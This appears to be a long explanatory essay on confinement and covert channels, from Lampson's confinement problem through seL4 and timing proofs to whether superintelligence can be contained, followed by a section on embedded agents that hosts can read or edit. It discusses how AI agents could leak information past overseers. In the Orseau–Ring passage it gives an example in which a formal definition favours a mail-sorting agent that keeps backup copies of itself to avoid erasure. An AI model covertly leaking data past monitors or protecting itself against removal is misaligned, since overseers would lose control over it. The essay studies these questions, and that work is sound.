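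An ordinary program may have been written to leak a credit score rather than some random part of a file, although the case for the first condition assumes it has no reason to. In Lampson's setting, the owner writes the service and may intend to steal with it, so the owner can decide in advance which fact is worth leaking. For example, a tax program could use its bill to report only whether the customer earns more than a million dollars. To rely on the first condition, a customer must therefore rule out a strategic programmer as well as a strategic program. An agent can also read the data first and then choose what to leak, including a fact that no programmer thought of.

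Preventing the agents from having knowledge in common looks hard when they are built on language models, which learn from much of the same public text. Schroeder de Witt admits that it is unclear what tools could control common knowledge, whereas tools for controlling access to files are well developed.

The condition on capacity is easiest to meet when each leaked bit does only a small part of the harm. Model weights are the clearest case, if a small part of them is worth far less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues assume. The condition can be very strict for a single fact. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, but a diagnosis that applies to one patient in a thousand has only 0.011 bits per patient, so the channel's capacity would have to be below that.

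Even that may not be low enough, because a receiver can profit from a hint. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false, one use of a channel with a 40 percent error rate carries only 0.029 bits about it, far less than the fact's entropy of 1 bit. The insurer would still be right 60 percent of the time instead of 50, which could be worth a lot of money over thousands of patients. Customers should use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt gives elsewhere in the same note, that the channel must carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

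A more capable overseer can read messages more closely and find more channels, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this mostly reduces the number of bits that get through, while more capable agents get better at using the few that remain. The note has no experiment of its own to support this argument. It advises designing systems so that whatever still leaks cannot do unacceptable harm, and this advice does not depend on whether overseers or agents improve faster.

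### Earlier work on the value of a leak

Researchers knew long before 2026 that leaking even a few bits could do serious harm. Proctor and Neumann considered a system that would be compromised if the answer to "one crucial yes-or-no question" leaked. They concluded that either the answer must stop being secret within a split second or every covert channel must be extremely slow.

Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures how much programs reveal, had expressed the difference mathematically. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), measured a leak by how much it improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Mário Alvim and colleagues, in *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (2012), let the analyst choose a gain function, which assigns a value to every combination of a guess and a true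 secret. Guessing a diagnosis correctly can then count for more than guessing a postal code correctly. The size of the leak is the increase in the attacker's expected gain.

This approach shows that limiting the number of bits leaked also limits how much the attacker's expected gain can grow. Suppose the attacker receives one of N possible messages and makes the best guess available for each, and that no guess ever has a negative gain. Each message's contribution to the expected gain is at most what the attacker could have expected without any message, because the attacker could have made the same guess anyway. The N contributions together are therefore at most N times that amount, so one bit can at most double the expected gain. This holds for every gain function that is never negative, so it also holds when the agents pick the most damaging fact themselves.

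Doubling can be enough, because it makes an attacker who has a 50 percent chance of guessing a fact certain of it. The limit also disappears if the attacker loses something by guessing wrong. For example, a blackmailer might gain $100,000 from a true accusation and lose $200,000 from a false one, with both equally likely. Without information, accusing would lose $50,000 on average, so the blackmailer stays silent and gains nothing. With one reliable bit, the blackmailer accuses only the guilty and gains $50,000 on average. Since the gain without the bit was zero, the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

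Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this literature and says the new element is who decides what a leak is worth. In quantitative information flow, the analyst writes down the gain function beforehand, while strategic agents can choose their own target and may know things the analyst does not. This distinction is real but limited, since an analyst can already calculate the worst result over many gain functions. The work contributes more to how people argue about AI agents. An engineer who promises that an agent can leak no more than a few bits must also say what the worst few bits would be. A customer who knows this can keep that information out of the agent's reach, unless the agent needs it for the job.

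## Can a system be proved to confine a program?

Lampson's case for confinement relied on a list of channels that nobody could show was complete. A mathematical proof would not need the list if it showed that nothing one program does affects what another can observe. Researchers have completed such a proof for a working operating system kernel. But the proof covers only the effects in its model of the machine, and that model leaves out most of what a program can learn by measuring time.

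### Access rules and virtual time

Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation answered Lampson in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). Lipner treated confinement as a case of military secrecy, which already had a rule, called the star-property, that forbids a process that has read secret data from writing to anything less secret. In the tax example, the system would label the customer's figures confidential, and the tax program, once it had read them, could write only to storage with the same label. The owner's programs have no permission to read that storage, so the tax program can't pass them the figures through files or messages, whatever its code contains. Lipner counted file locks as storage, so they need labels too. Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* give Lipner's view that finding every object that needs a label is difficult but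 possible.

Lipner also accepted the high water mark rule, which gives each new object the label of the most secret thing its creator has read. Jerome Saltzer of MIT pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) that this rule can itself open a channel. If other programs can detect that an object exists, even without permission to read it, a confined program can send a 10-bit number by creating that many objects for an outsider to count. The star-property seems to avoid the problem by forbidding a program to create objects that less secret programs can detect. Saltzer suggested renaming the star-property the "confinement property".

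Neither rule helps with leaks through timing. For those, Lipner suggested giving each process its own virtual clock. If the clock advanced one tick for each instruction the program executed, a heavy load from another program would not affect it. Lipner concluded that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University lecture notes, 2007).

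The penalty arises because sharing is efficient only when the system gives spare capacity to any program that can use it, and the amount of spare capacity reveals what other programs are doing. On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, a programmer recalls two colleagues who sent messages through the machine's handling of memory about as fast as email. Programs could send messages in a similar way through their demand for the processor. To close that channel, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle whenever those programs didn't need them.

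### Noninterference

Access rules describe a mechanism, and Saltzer's example shows that data can leak while the mechanism works as intended. J. A. Goguen and J. Meseguer of SRI International defined the result that a mechanism should achieve. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), they model a system as a machine that has a state, changes it in response to users' commands, and shows each user some output. One group of users, G, does not interfere with a user v if, for every possible sequence of commands w,

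view(v, w) = view(v, purge(w)).

Here purge(w) is the sequence w with all of G's commands deleted, and view(v, w) is what v sees after the machine has carried out w. If deleting G's commands never changes v's output, v can't learn anything from that output about what G did, or even whether G did anything. The requirement applies in one direction only, so v may still affect G.

Lampson's file lock makes a small test case. The machine has one file, which the service can open for reading or close. The owner's program can ask to write to the file, and the machine refuses if the service has it open. In the repaired version, the supervisor uses Lampson's private copies and accepts every request to write.

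| Commands | Owner's result, original machine | Owner's result, repaired machine |
|---|---|---|
| Service opens the file; owner asks to write | Refused | Accepted |
| The same with the service's command deleted | Accepted | Accepted |

The original machine fails because the two results differ. The repaired machine passes this test, but the definition covers every sequence of commands, and there are infinitely many. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces the task to checking single steps. The analyst first decides which states look alike to the observer, and then proves three things:

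- In states that look alike, the observer's commands produce the same output.
- A command from someone who must not interfere leaves the state looking the same to the observer.
- If two states look alike, they still look alike after the same command.

The machine then satisfies the equation for every sequence, by induction on the sequence's length. The original machine can't meet all three conditions. If the owner's view of the state includes the lock, the service changes that view by opening the file. If the view leaves the lock out, two states that look the same to the owner produce different answers to the same request. On the repaired machine, the owner's view consists of the file's contents and whether the owner has the file open, and the service can change neither.

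A private copy takes up disk space, and the supervisor makes one only if the service was reading the file. An owner who can check the free space before and after writing can still read the bit. The proof above remains correct for its machine, which has no command for checking free space, but it doesn't apply to a real computer that has one. Adding the command to the model would expose the leak, and the supervisor could close it by always reserving space for a copy in advance.

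### The separation kernel

The surest way to keep programs from interfering is to give each one its own computer. Proctor and Neumann, who favored separate processors, noted that wholly unconnected machines have no covert channels between them, but that people must then carry data from one to another by hand. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed a separation kernel, whose only function is to imitate separate machines on one processor. Each program's environment should be indistinguishable from a private computer connected to the others only by known wires. The kernel contains no rules about secrecy, leaving those to the few trusted programs that need them.

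An early example, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at a British military laboratory and occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. Each program had a fixed region of memory and exclusive use of its own devices. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory while bypassing the processor's protection. They also left out scheduling, so each program ran until it gave up the processor. A program could therefore have signaled to the next one by how long it ran, if the next one had a clock. Rushby's conditions for separation cover the machine's states and outputs, but not how long operations take.

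Most systems need some communication, so they can't be proved completely isolated. Rushby's solution was to analyze the system as if the known channels had been removed. If two programs communicate through a shared object X, the analyst replaces X with X1 in one program's references and X2 in the other's. If the programs are then completely isolated, X must have been their only channel. Rushby conceded in 1981 that this indirect argument might look specious, and reported in 1992 that other researchers had found a subtle flaw in it, although the method for proving complete isolation had held up.

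The replacement was a form of noninterference that lets information pass from one party to another only through a third. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they reach a network. The side that handles readable text may affect the network side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for addresses. A customer needs this kind of rule for Lampson's masked bill, which should reach the owner only through a trusted intermediary. Goguen and Meseguer first defined such rules incorrectly, and Rushby argued that a later pair of researchers had a sound definition but an incorrect theorem for checking it. A computer checked Rushby's own version of the theorem. The definition controls only the route information takes, so somebody must separately establish what the intermediary lets through.

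### What the seL4 proof covers

These early proofs mostly concerned designs, and programmers can make mistakes when they turn a design into code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), reported a computer-checked proof about the 8,830 lines of C code in seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to a few basic services). The proof shows that, under stated conditions, seL4 enforces a variant of the noninterference Rushby described. Programs run in separate partitions, and information flows between partitions only where the configuration allows. The attacker in the model controls all the programs that run after the system starts, knows all the code, and can attempt any instruction or request to the kernel. The theorem therefore covers arbitrary programs, as Lampson wanted, including a copy of Linux running in a partition.

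The work took 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof that the C code follows its specification, which had taken about 25 person-years. It uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability to use an object, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability is deleted. A program could therefore delete its own capability and detect whether another program still held one. Murray and colleagues required the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can reach, so that no partition deletes the last one. They also found places where the specification left a choice open and the code used hidden data to make it. They had to make the specification more exact to complete the proof.

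The result depends on conditions of two kinds. Some restrict how engineers may use the system:

- It runs on a single processor, with a fixed schedule that gives each partition time slices of fixed length.
- Devices do not use direct memory access, and the only interrupt (a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing) comes from the kernel's own timer.
- The permitted connections between partitions stay the same after the system has started.

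Others are assumptions about parts of the system the proof did not cover, including the startup code, the hardware, and about 450 lines of code written in the processor's own language. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors. The Foundation has also announced that the isolation proof is complete for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that work on processors with several cores, each of which can run its own program, was still in progress in July 2026.

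The assumption about hardware matters most for confinement. Murray and colleagues describe a version of seL4 for a new processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave a message in them for the next, and the proof might still succeed because its model has no such registers. The seL4 Foundation states that the model does not capture every information channel, so the secrecy guarantee holds only for the channels in the model.

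The model's main omission is how long each operation takes, although it includes timer interrupts, so programs can observe time coarsely. Murray and colleagues knew of at least one resulting leak, in which a partition could delay the start of the next one by making a request to the kernel just before its own time slice ended. They listed shared caches as another source of timing channels and left both to conventional countermeasures. They doubted that anyone could fully exclude such channels on ordinary modern hardware.

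### Protecting time as well as memory

In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that kernels should nevertheless try to prevent leaks through timing, just as they already prevent programs from reading one another's memory. Their version of seL4 is designed to stop one program from leaving anything behind in the hardware that could change another program's speed. Unlike Lipner's virtual time, it does not hide the clock.

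The kernel divides large caches between programs. A memory address determines which part of a cache can hold the data at that address, so the kernel can give two programs pages of memory that never compete for the same part. Pages that do compete for the same part form a set called a color. A cache of size S that can hold w blocks for each position has S / (w × P) colors, where P is the size of a page. On the Intel processor in the experiments, a 256-kilobyte cache with w = 8 and 4-kilobyte pages has eight colors, which the kernel can split between two programs. The smallest cache, with 32 kilobytes, has only one color, so the kernel can't divide it and must empty it whenever it switches programs.

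Emptying a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so a program can send a message by varying the delay. To prevent this, the kernel always waits as long as the worst case would take. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel. With a shared copy, a program could leak 395 bits a second by choosing which requests to make, because each request left different traces of the kernel's code in the cache. Finally, the kernel stops one program from setting a timer to interrupt another.

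Ge and colleagues measured the channels with and without these defenses. The table gives their estimates for the Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per use. The last column gives the highest estimate that a protected channel would plausibly produce if it had no leak, so a larger figure in the column before it indicates a leak.

| Part of the processor | Unprotected | Protected | Consistent with no leak up to |
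|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smallest instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Store of recent address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Store of recent jump targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

All but two of the channels closed. One of the remaining two is negligible, but the leak through the second-level cache is large enough to matter. If a program could use it 500 times a second, the rate in the experiment with the shared kernel, it would leak 25 bits a second, enough for a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues attributed the leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data the program is likely to need soon. Turning it off reduced the figure to 6.4. The processor offered no precise way to clear the state that the previous program left in the prefetcher.

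The defenses reduced performance much less than Lipner had feared. Switching programs took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3 percent of a 10-millisecond time slice, instead of a fraction of a microsecond. With half the cache and all the defenses on, the worst-affected test program on the Intel processor ran 5.5 percent slower, and another ran 0.1 percent slower. One program on an Arm processor ran 2 percent faster, because the program it shared the processor with could no longer push its data out of the cache. But the other program in these tests was always busy, so the figures don't include the processor time that a fixed schedule wastes when a program has nothing to do, which had worried the Multics programmers.

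The design also forbids most of the sharing that makes large computers economical. To confine a program, Ge and colleagues allow only one partition to run at a time, even on a processor with several cores, because two programs running together can signal to each other through the connection to memory. They thought closing that channel was probably impossible on existing hardware. For cloud computing, where customers' programs must run simultaneously, they gave up on preventing covert channels and tried only to stop one customer from spying on another who does not cooperate. Their defenses stopped a known attack in which a program recovers an encryption key by watching the cache from another core.

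Measurements can reveal a leak but can't prove that none exists. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a contract specifying which of its parts the kernel can divide or clear. The proof must show that the time an instruction takes depends only on parts of the hardware that belong to the program itself or that the kernel has just reset, but it doesn't need the exact time. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a new instruction for processors based on RISC-V, an open design. The instruction clears the parts that can leak information and makes the switch between programs take the same time whatever ran before. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, expressed time protection in a form that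 other researchers could connect to the 2013 proof.

As of September 2026, the proof was unfinished. One obstacle is that two programs can produce the same results but use memory differently. The existing seL4 proofs use an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell. In *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection* (2025), Liang worked on showing that if the Haskell version stays within its own part of memory, the C version does too. In *Where are we with time protection?*, a talk at the 2026 seL4 Summit, Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reported that a new approach to the C code had removed the main reason the project had been breaking so much existing work. He also presented new ways for partitions on a RISC-V processor to communicate without undoing the time protection. His *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* acknowledges that the effort relies entirely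 on the contract with the hardware.

### Spectre and the hardware model

In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that showed how much real processors differ from the usual model of them. In that model, a processor carries out a program's instructions in order, and an instruction the program never reaches has no effect. Real processors save time by speculating, which means that when the next step depends on a test whose result isn't ready, the processor guesses the result and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work and returns to the correct path.

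The processor discards the results, but data it loaded during the discarded work can remain in the cache, where another program can detect it by timing its own access to memory. An attacker who can influence the guesses can therefore make even an error-free program handle a secret in a way that its instructions, followed correctly, would never allow, and then recover the secret through the cache. Ge and colleagues concluded that covert channels are dangerous even without a malicious program in the victim's system, because the wrongly guessed instructions act as the sender.

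The seL4 theorem never covered timing, so Spectre did not make it false. But Spectre did weaken other programs' defenses against timing leaks. Cryptographers had long written programs whose running time did not depend on the secret key, and *Granite* (2026) describes how Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, undermined the assumptions behind this practice. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one, are exposed to the same weakness when they share a processor's caches and prediction circuits. *Granite* adds that researchers continue to find new attacks despite years of countermeasures. Adding a countermeasure for each newly discovered attack is closer to Lampson's list than to a proof.

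*Granite* describes a way to include the processor in the proof. A contract states exactly which events may affect timing, such as the memory addresses a program uses and the outcomes of its tests. The designers then prove that the processor's circuits reveal nothing more through timing. This replaces an assumption about the hardware with a theorem, but other assumptions remain. *SCHERI* (2026), which aims to keep speculation from revealing secrets, considers an attacker who can observe caches, predictors and competition for shared circuits. It excludes attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, or that deliberately induce faults.

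### Does computability theory rule out confinement?

A different objection is that confinement is impossible even with perfect hardware. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues based this objection on the halting problem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

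Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that some algorithm can always decide whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so we could use the algorithm to decide whether T stops on I. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for every program and input. Therefore no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm.

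The proof is sound, but it rules out only perfect prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Lampson's supervisor doesn't have to predict harm, because it restricts what any program can do. If the harmful step in the example requires a network connection and the container has none, that step fails whether or not T stops. The seL4 theorem doesn't rely on prediction either, since it allows the attacker to run any instructions.

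Alfonseca and colleagues' own proof relies on isolation. It requires that T do no harm while running, which they justify by noting that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's theorem, is isolated from the outside world. Elsewhere they consider putting a superintelligent machine in a cage that blocks all signals, but object that people would lose its benefits.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent anyone from verifying the container. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary kernel leaks, since someone could write a kernel that leaks only after T stops. Engineers don't need one, because they can design a single kernel whose properties they can prove. Alfonseca and colleagues reply to a similar point that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would need to be unrestricted to be useful. That is a good reason to doubt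 that anyone could verify the machine, but the container can stay small and simple however complex its contents are.

Their theorem does apply to a gatekeeper that must let every harmless output through and stop every harmful one. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing any output it cannot show to be safe, but it will then refuse some useful ones. It can also enforce a simpler rule that ignores consequences, such as allowing only four possible prices on a bill. Such a rule can exclude less when people want more varied outputs from the confined program. A proof about the kernel also does not cover what people do with an output.

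## Why can the environment that computes an agent read it or change it?

Lampson's customer worried about what a program might pass to the outside. In the reverse problem, the program needs protection from the machine that runs it, which holds its code, memory and plans. Much of the theory of this problem comes from researchers who wanted a mathematical definition of an intelligent agent, not from security research. The standard definition placed the agent outside its environment, where nothing in that environment could read or change it.

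### An agent outside its world

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number the agent tries to maximize. Nothing else passes between them. The agent computes its actions outside the environment, which cannot read or change that computation.

The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for its action at step k, which in simplified notation is

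aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum runs over every possible environment program q that would produce the observations and rewards under consideration in response to AIXI's actions. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. The earlier sums run over possible observations and rewards, and the maxima over AIXI's possible actions, up to a final step m. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

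The environment programs in this formula receive only AIXI's actions. They cannot read or change its code or memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no machine in any of the worlds it considers could run it.

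Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and contrast them with embedded agents, which are part of the environment they act on. An embedded agent has no sharply defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it. Every real agent is embedded. A robot that modeled itself the way AIXI does could not represent rain getting into its processor.

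### Moving the program into the environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) puts the agent into its environment in two steps, starting from two earlier definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg scored an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest score, but it would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell instead asked which program does best on a particular computer with a fixed amount of time per step, where a program that misses the deadline gets a default action. Orseau and Ring combined these definitions and let the agent rewrite itself, but the environment still could not access the agent's code or memory.

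Their first step, space embedding, moves the code and memory into the environment. At each time step, the agent's current program outputs a candidate for its next program. The environment takes the candidate and returns the program that will actually run, which may be the candidate, an altered version or something unrelated. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, because the agent and the environment can write any message into the memory they share. The value of a program is

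V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h′) [γₜ u(h′, πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)].

The first sum runs over all candidates, and the second over all programs that the environment might return. The symbols have these meanings:

- πₜ is the program that runs at step t, π′ₜ is the candidate it proposes, and πₜ(π′ₜ) is the probability that it proposes that candidate.
- h is the record of all programs and candidates before step t, and h′ is that record plus πₜ and π′ₜ.
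- ρ is a model of the environment, and ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h′) is the probability that it returns the program πₜ₊₁.
- u is the utility of what has happened so far, between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights of all steps add up to 1.

The best agent is the initial program π₁ that has the highest value. Suppose an agent sorts mail, utility is 1 at each step in which it sorts some and 0 otherwise, and the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The agent always proposes to continue unchanged, but at each step the environment has a 10 percent chance of erasing it permanently. Its value is 0.9 × ½ + 0.9² × ¼ + 0.9³ × ⅛ + …, or about 0.82. A second program sorts mail equally well but also keeps backup copies of itself, which reduces the chance of erasure to 1 percent and raises the value to about 0.98. The definition therefore favors the agent that protects its own code, even though utility depends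 only on sorting mail.

AIXI's formula has no term for such a calculation. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI cannot even in principle predict that people will one day give it new sensors or more efficient code. A space-embedded agent can, because those people are part of its environment.

Once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that checks for π's code and gives π a reward of 0 at every step, but gives every other agent a reward of 1. An environment can also make a dualistic agent, whose code is outside the environment, do badly. For example, it can make the agent's first action an irreversible mistake, but then every agent that takes the same action suffers the same loss. An environment with access to the code can give different rewards to two programs that behave identically.

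One agent can still be the best on average despite this result. An environment that singles out a complicated program must contain a description of that program, so a measure that favors simple environments gives such an environment little weight. The result matters more in practice when somebody in the environment has a copy of the agent's code and a motive to use it.

### Letting the environment do the computing

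A space-embedded agent still gets its thinking done for free, because an idealized outside computer works out each candidate at once, however long the calculation. Orseau and Ring's second step, space-time embedding, removes that computer, and the environment itself carries out the agent's program. In the equation, the probability πₜ(π′ₜ) used to come from the agent, and now it comes from ρ as well. The two stages of each step then merge into one:

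V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step t, the sum runs over everything it might contain, and the other symbols mean what they did before. The designers choose π₁, up to some maximum length, and ρ determines everything afterward. The equation needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that set the first program, such as its programmers, genuinely choose.

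They illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent is a square of cells whose starting pattern the designers choose. Utility is 1 while a critical part of the pattern, the agent's "heart", is intact, and 0 otherwise. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern is the one that avoids them for longest.

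A heart could be as simple as a two-by-two block of live cells. Each cell in the block has three live neighbors, so the block never changes if nothing touches it. If a glider gives one of these cells a fourth live neighbor, the cell dies at the next tick. The same rule preserves the heart and lets the glider destroy it, and it applies equally to the agent's cells and all others. Orseau and Ring add that the boundary between the agent and its environment may soon blur, since the heart can drift away from its original cells.

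Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful. The equation gives no method for finding a good starting program, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about ρ, which in reality is the universe. The model is more useful for working out what an environment can do to an agent.

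### Matching pennies

How much an agent loses by being readable depends on the situation. The game of matching pennies is a simple example of the worst case. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins a dollar from the second if the choices match and loses a dollar to the second otherwise. Suppose the first player is a program that its opponent can read.

| How the program chooses | What the opponent can read | How often the opponent wins |
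|---|---|---|
| By a fixed rule | The rule | Always |
| With a fair coin | The program but not the coin | Half the time |
| With a fair coin | The program and the coin | Always |

A complicated rule doesn't help, because an opponent with enough computing power can run it, see that the program will choose heads, and play tails. If the program flips a private coin instead, the opponent learns from the code only that it will flip. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the opponent's best strategy wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so a fair coin gives the best protection. The protection disappears if the opponent can see how the coin landed before choosing. As with the insurer's noisy channel, even an unreliable view of the coin is worth money. An opponent who misreads the coin 40 percent of the time gains 20 cents a game on average.

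Many programs have no source of true randomness and calculate their "random" choices from a seed. This can work well against an opponent with limited computing time. According to *Repeated Matching Pennies* (2011), a player facing such an opponent can use n^δ random bits instead of n. If δ is one half, a seed of a thousand bits replaces a million random bits. But the seed has to stay secret, because an opponent who reads it can calculate every later choice.

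*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a game in which two players who know each other's code each choose heads or tails. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both programs loop forever. Two perfect predictions would also contradict each other, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. The paper avoids this contradiction with an imaginary device that can tell players whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a given value, and that answers at random when the two are equal. Players who consult it choose heads half the time. Each can know the other's code and the exact odds but not the next choice, because the device randomizes every answer separately. The players can therefore publish their programs as long as the device's random answers stay private.

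### What the host can do to the agent

The host doesn't have to predict the agent, because it runs the agent's program. In the equation for space-time embedding, the agent's earlier states are inputs to ρ and its next state is an output. The host can read the agent because it has access to the inputs, and it can change the agent because it controls the output.

A program's next step depends on its memory, so whatever carries out that step needs access to the memory, just as a processor fetches each instruction and number before using it. An agent can't hide its seed or its plans from the machine that has to work with them, unless it computes on them in encrypted form. But access does not guarantee understanding. Orseau and Ring remark that intelligent agents survive in our universe partly thanks to protective skulls, and nobody can yet copy a person's plans out of a brain. Computers offer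 much less protection, since their operators can routinely save a running program's complete state to a file.

The host can also overwrite what it stores. In matching pennies, it could edit the program to play heads every time, and then it wouldn't need to read the coin. An agent can't reliably detect such edits by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from its code, and recalculating it at every step. The host performs the calculation and can return the expected number even if the code has changed.

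Control over time and resources gives the host power over an agent even if the host never reads or edits the agent's memory. Suppose a program takes a default action when it misses its deadline, as in Russell's definition, and the default is heads. A host that always runs the program too slowly makes it play heads in every game. A host that can save and restore the program's state can also learn its choice in advance. The host lets the program choose, notes the choice, restores the earlier state, and then plays the real game against a program that has no memory of the first run. A fresh coin flip would make this prediction unreliable, but programs usually get their random bits from the host, which can supply the same ones twice.

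The last kind of exposure is physical. Orseau and Ring point out that an embedded agent cannot compute without affecting its environment. A processor draws current, gives off heat and emits radio waves, so traces of its work can reach observers who have no access to its memory. The surroundings can also affect the circuit.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that shows both directions at once. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate, that would run at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but this circuit had to work without one. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best of many designs, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The system tested every design on the real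 board instead of in a simulation. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target rate.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna. The experimenters had guarded only against the 50-hertz hum of the mains supply, by giving no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or less.

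Other circuits from this work also depended on laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the programmer decides in advance which outside influences to simulate. Lampson's list of channels and the hardware models behind kernel proofs are also limited to the influences someone thought to include.

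The PCs emitted these signals just by running, and a search process with no information about radio found a use for them. The experiment did not test whether the signals revealed anything about the PCs' data. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, took the result as a warning that machines much more capable than a genetic algorithm might use resources that their designers' models leave out. They argued that designers need to formally understand why such a machine should behave well, in addition to testing it.

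### How an embedded agent reasons about itself

Demski and Garrabrant mostly study how an embedded agent should think, but the agent they describe is also hard to protect, for two reasons. It has no sharply defined channels, so blocking every known input and output does not seal it off. It is also smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of its host or list every way the host might read it.

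An agent that can read its own code may run into a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved that "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It would then take the $5. The second half of the statement would be true because logic counts an if-then statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent never takes the $10. Proving the statement would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem implies that such a statement can be proved. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

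Work since 2025 has tried to bring AIXI into its environment. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct method, in which AIXI treats its own actions as more data to explain. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it. A tampering host could pick an agent's actions, but no program can generate the sequence of actions that causes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the probabilities removes the problem in deterministic environments. They do not know whether the agent would ever cause the failure by its own choices.

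### When being readable helps

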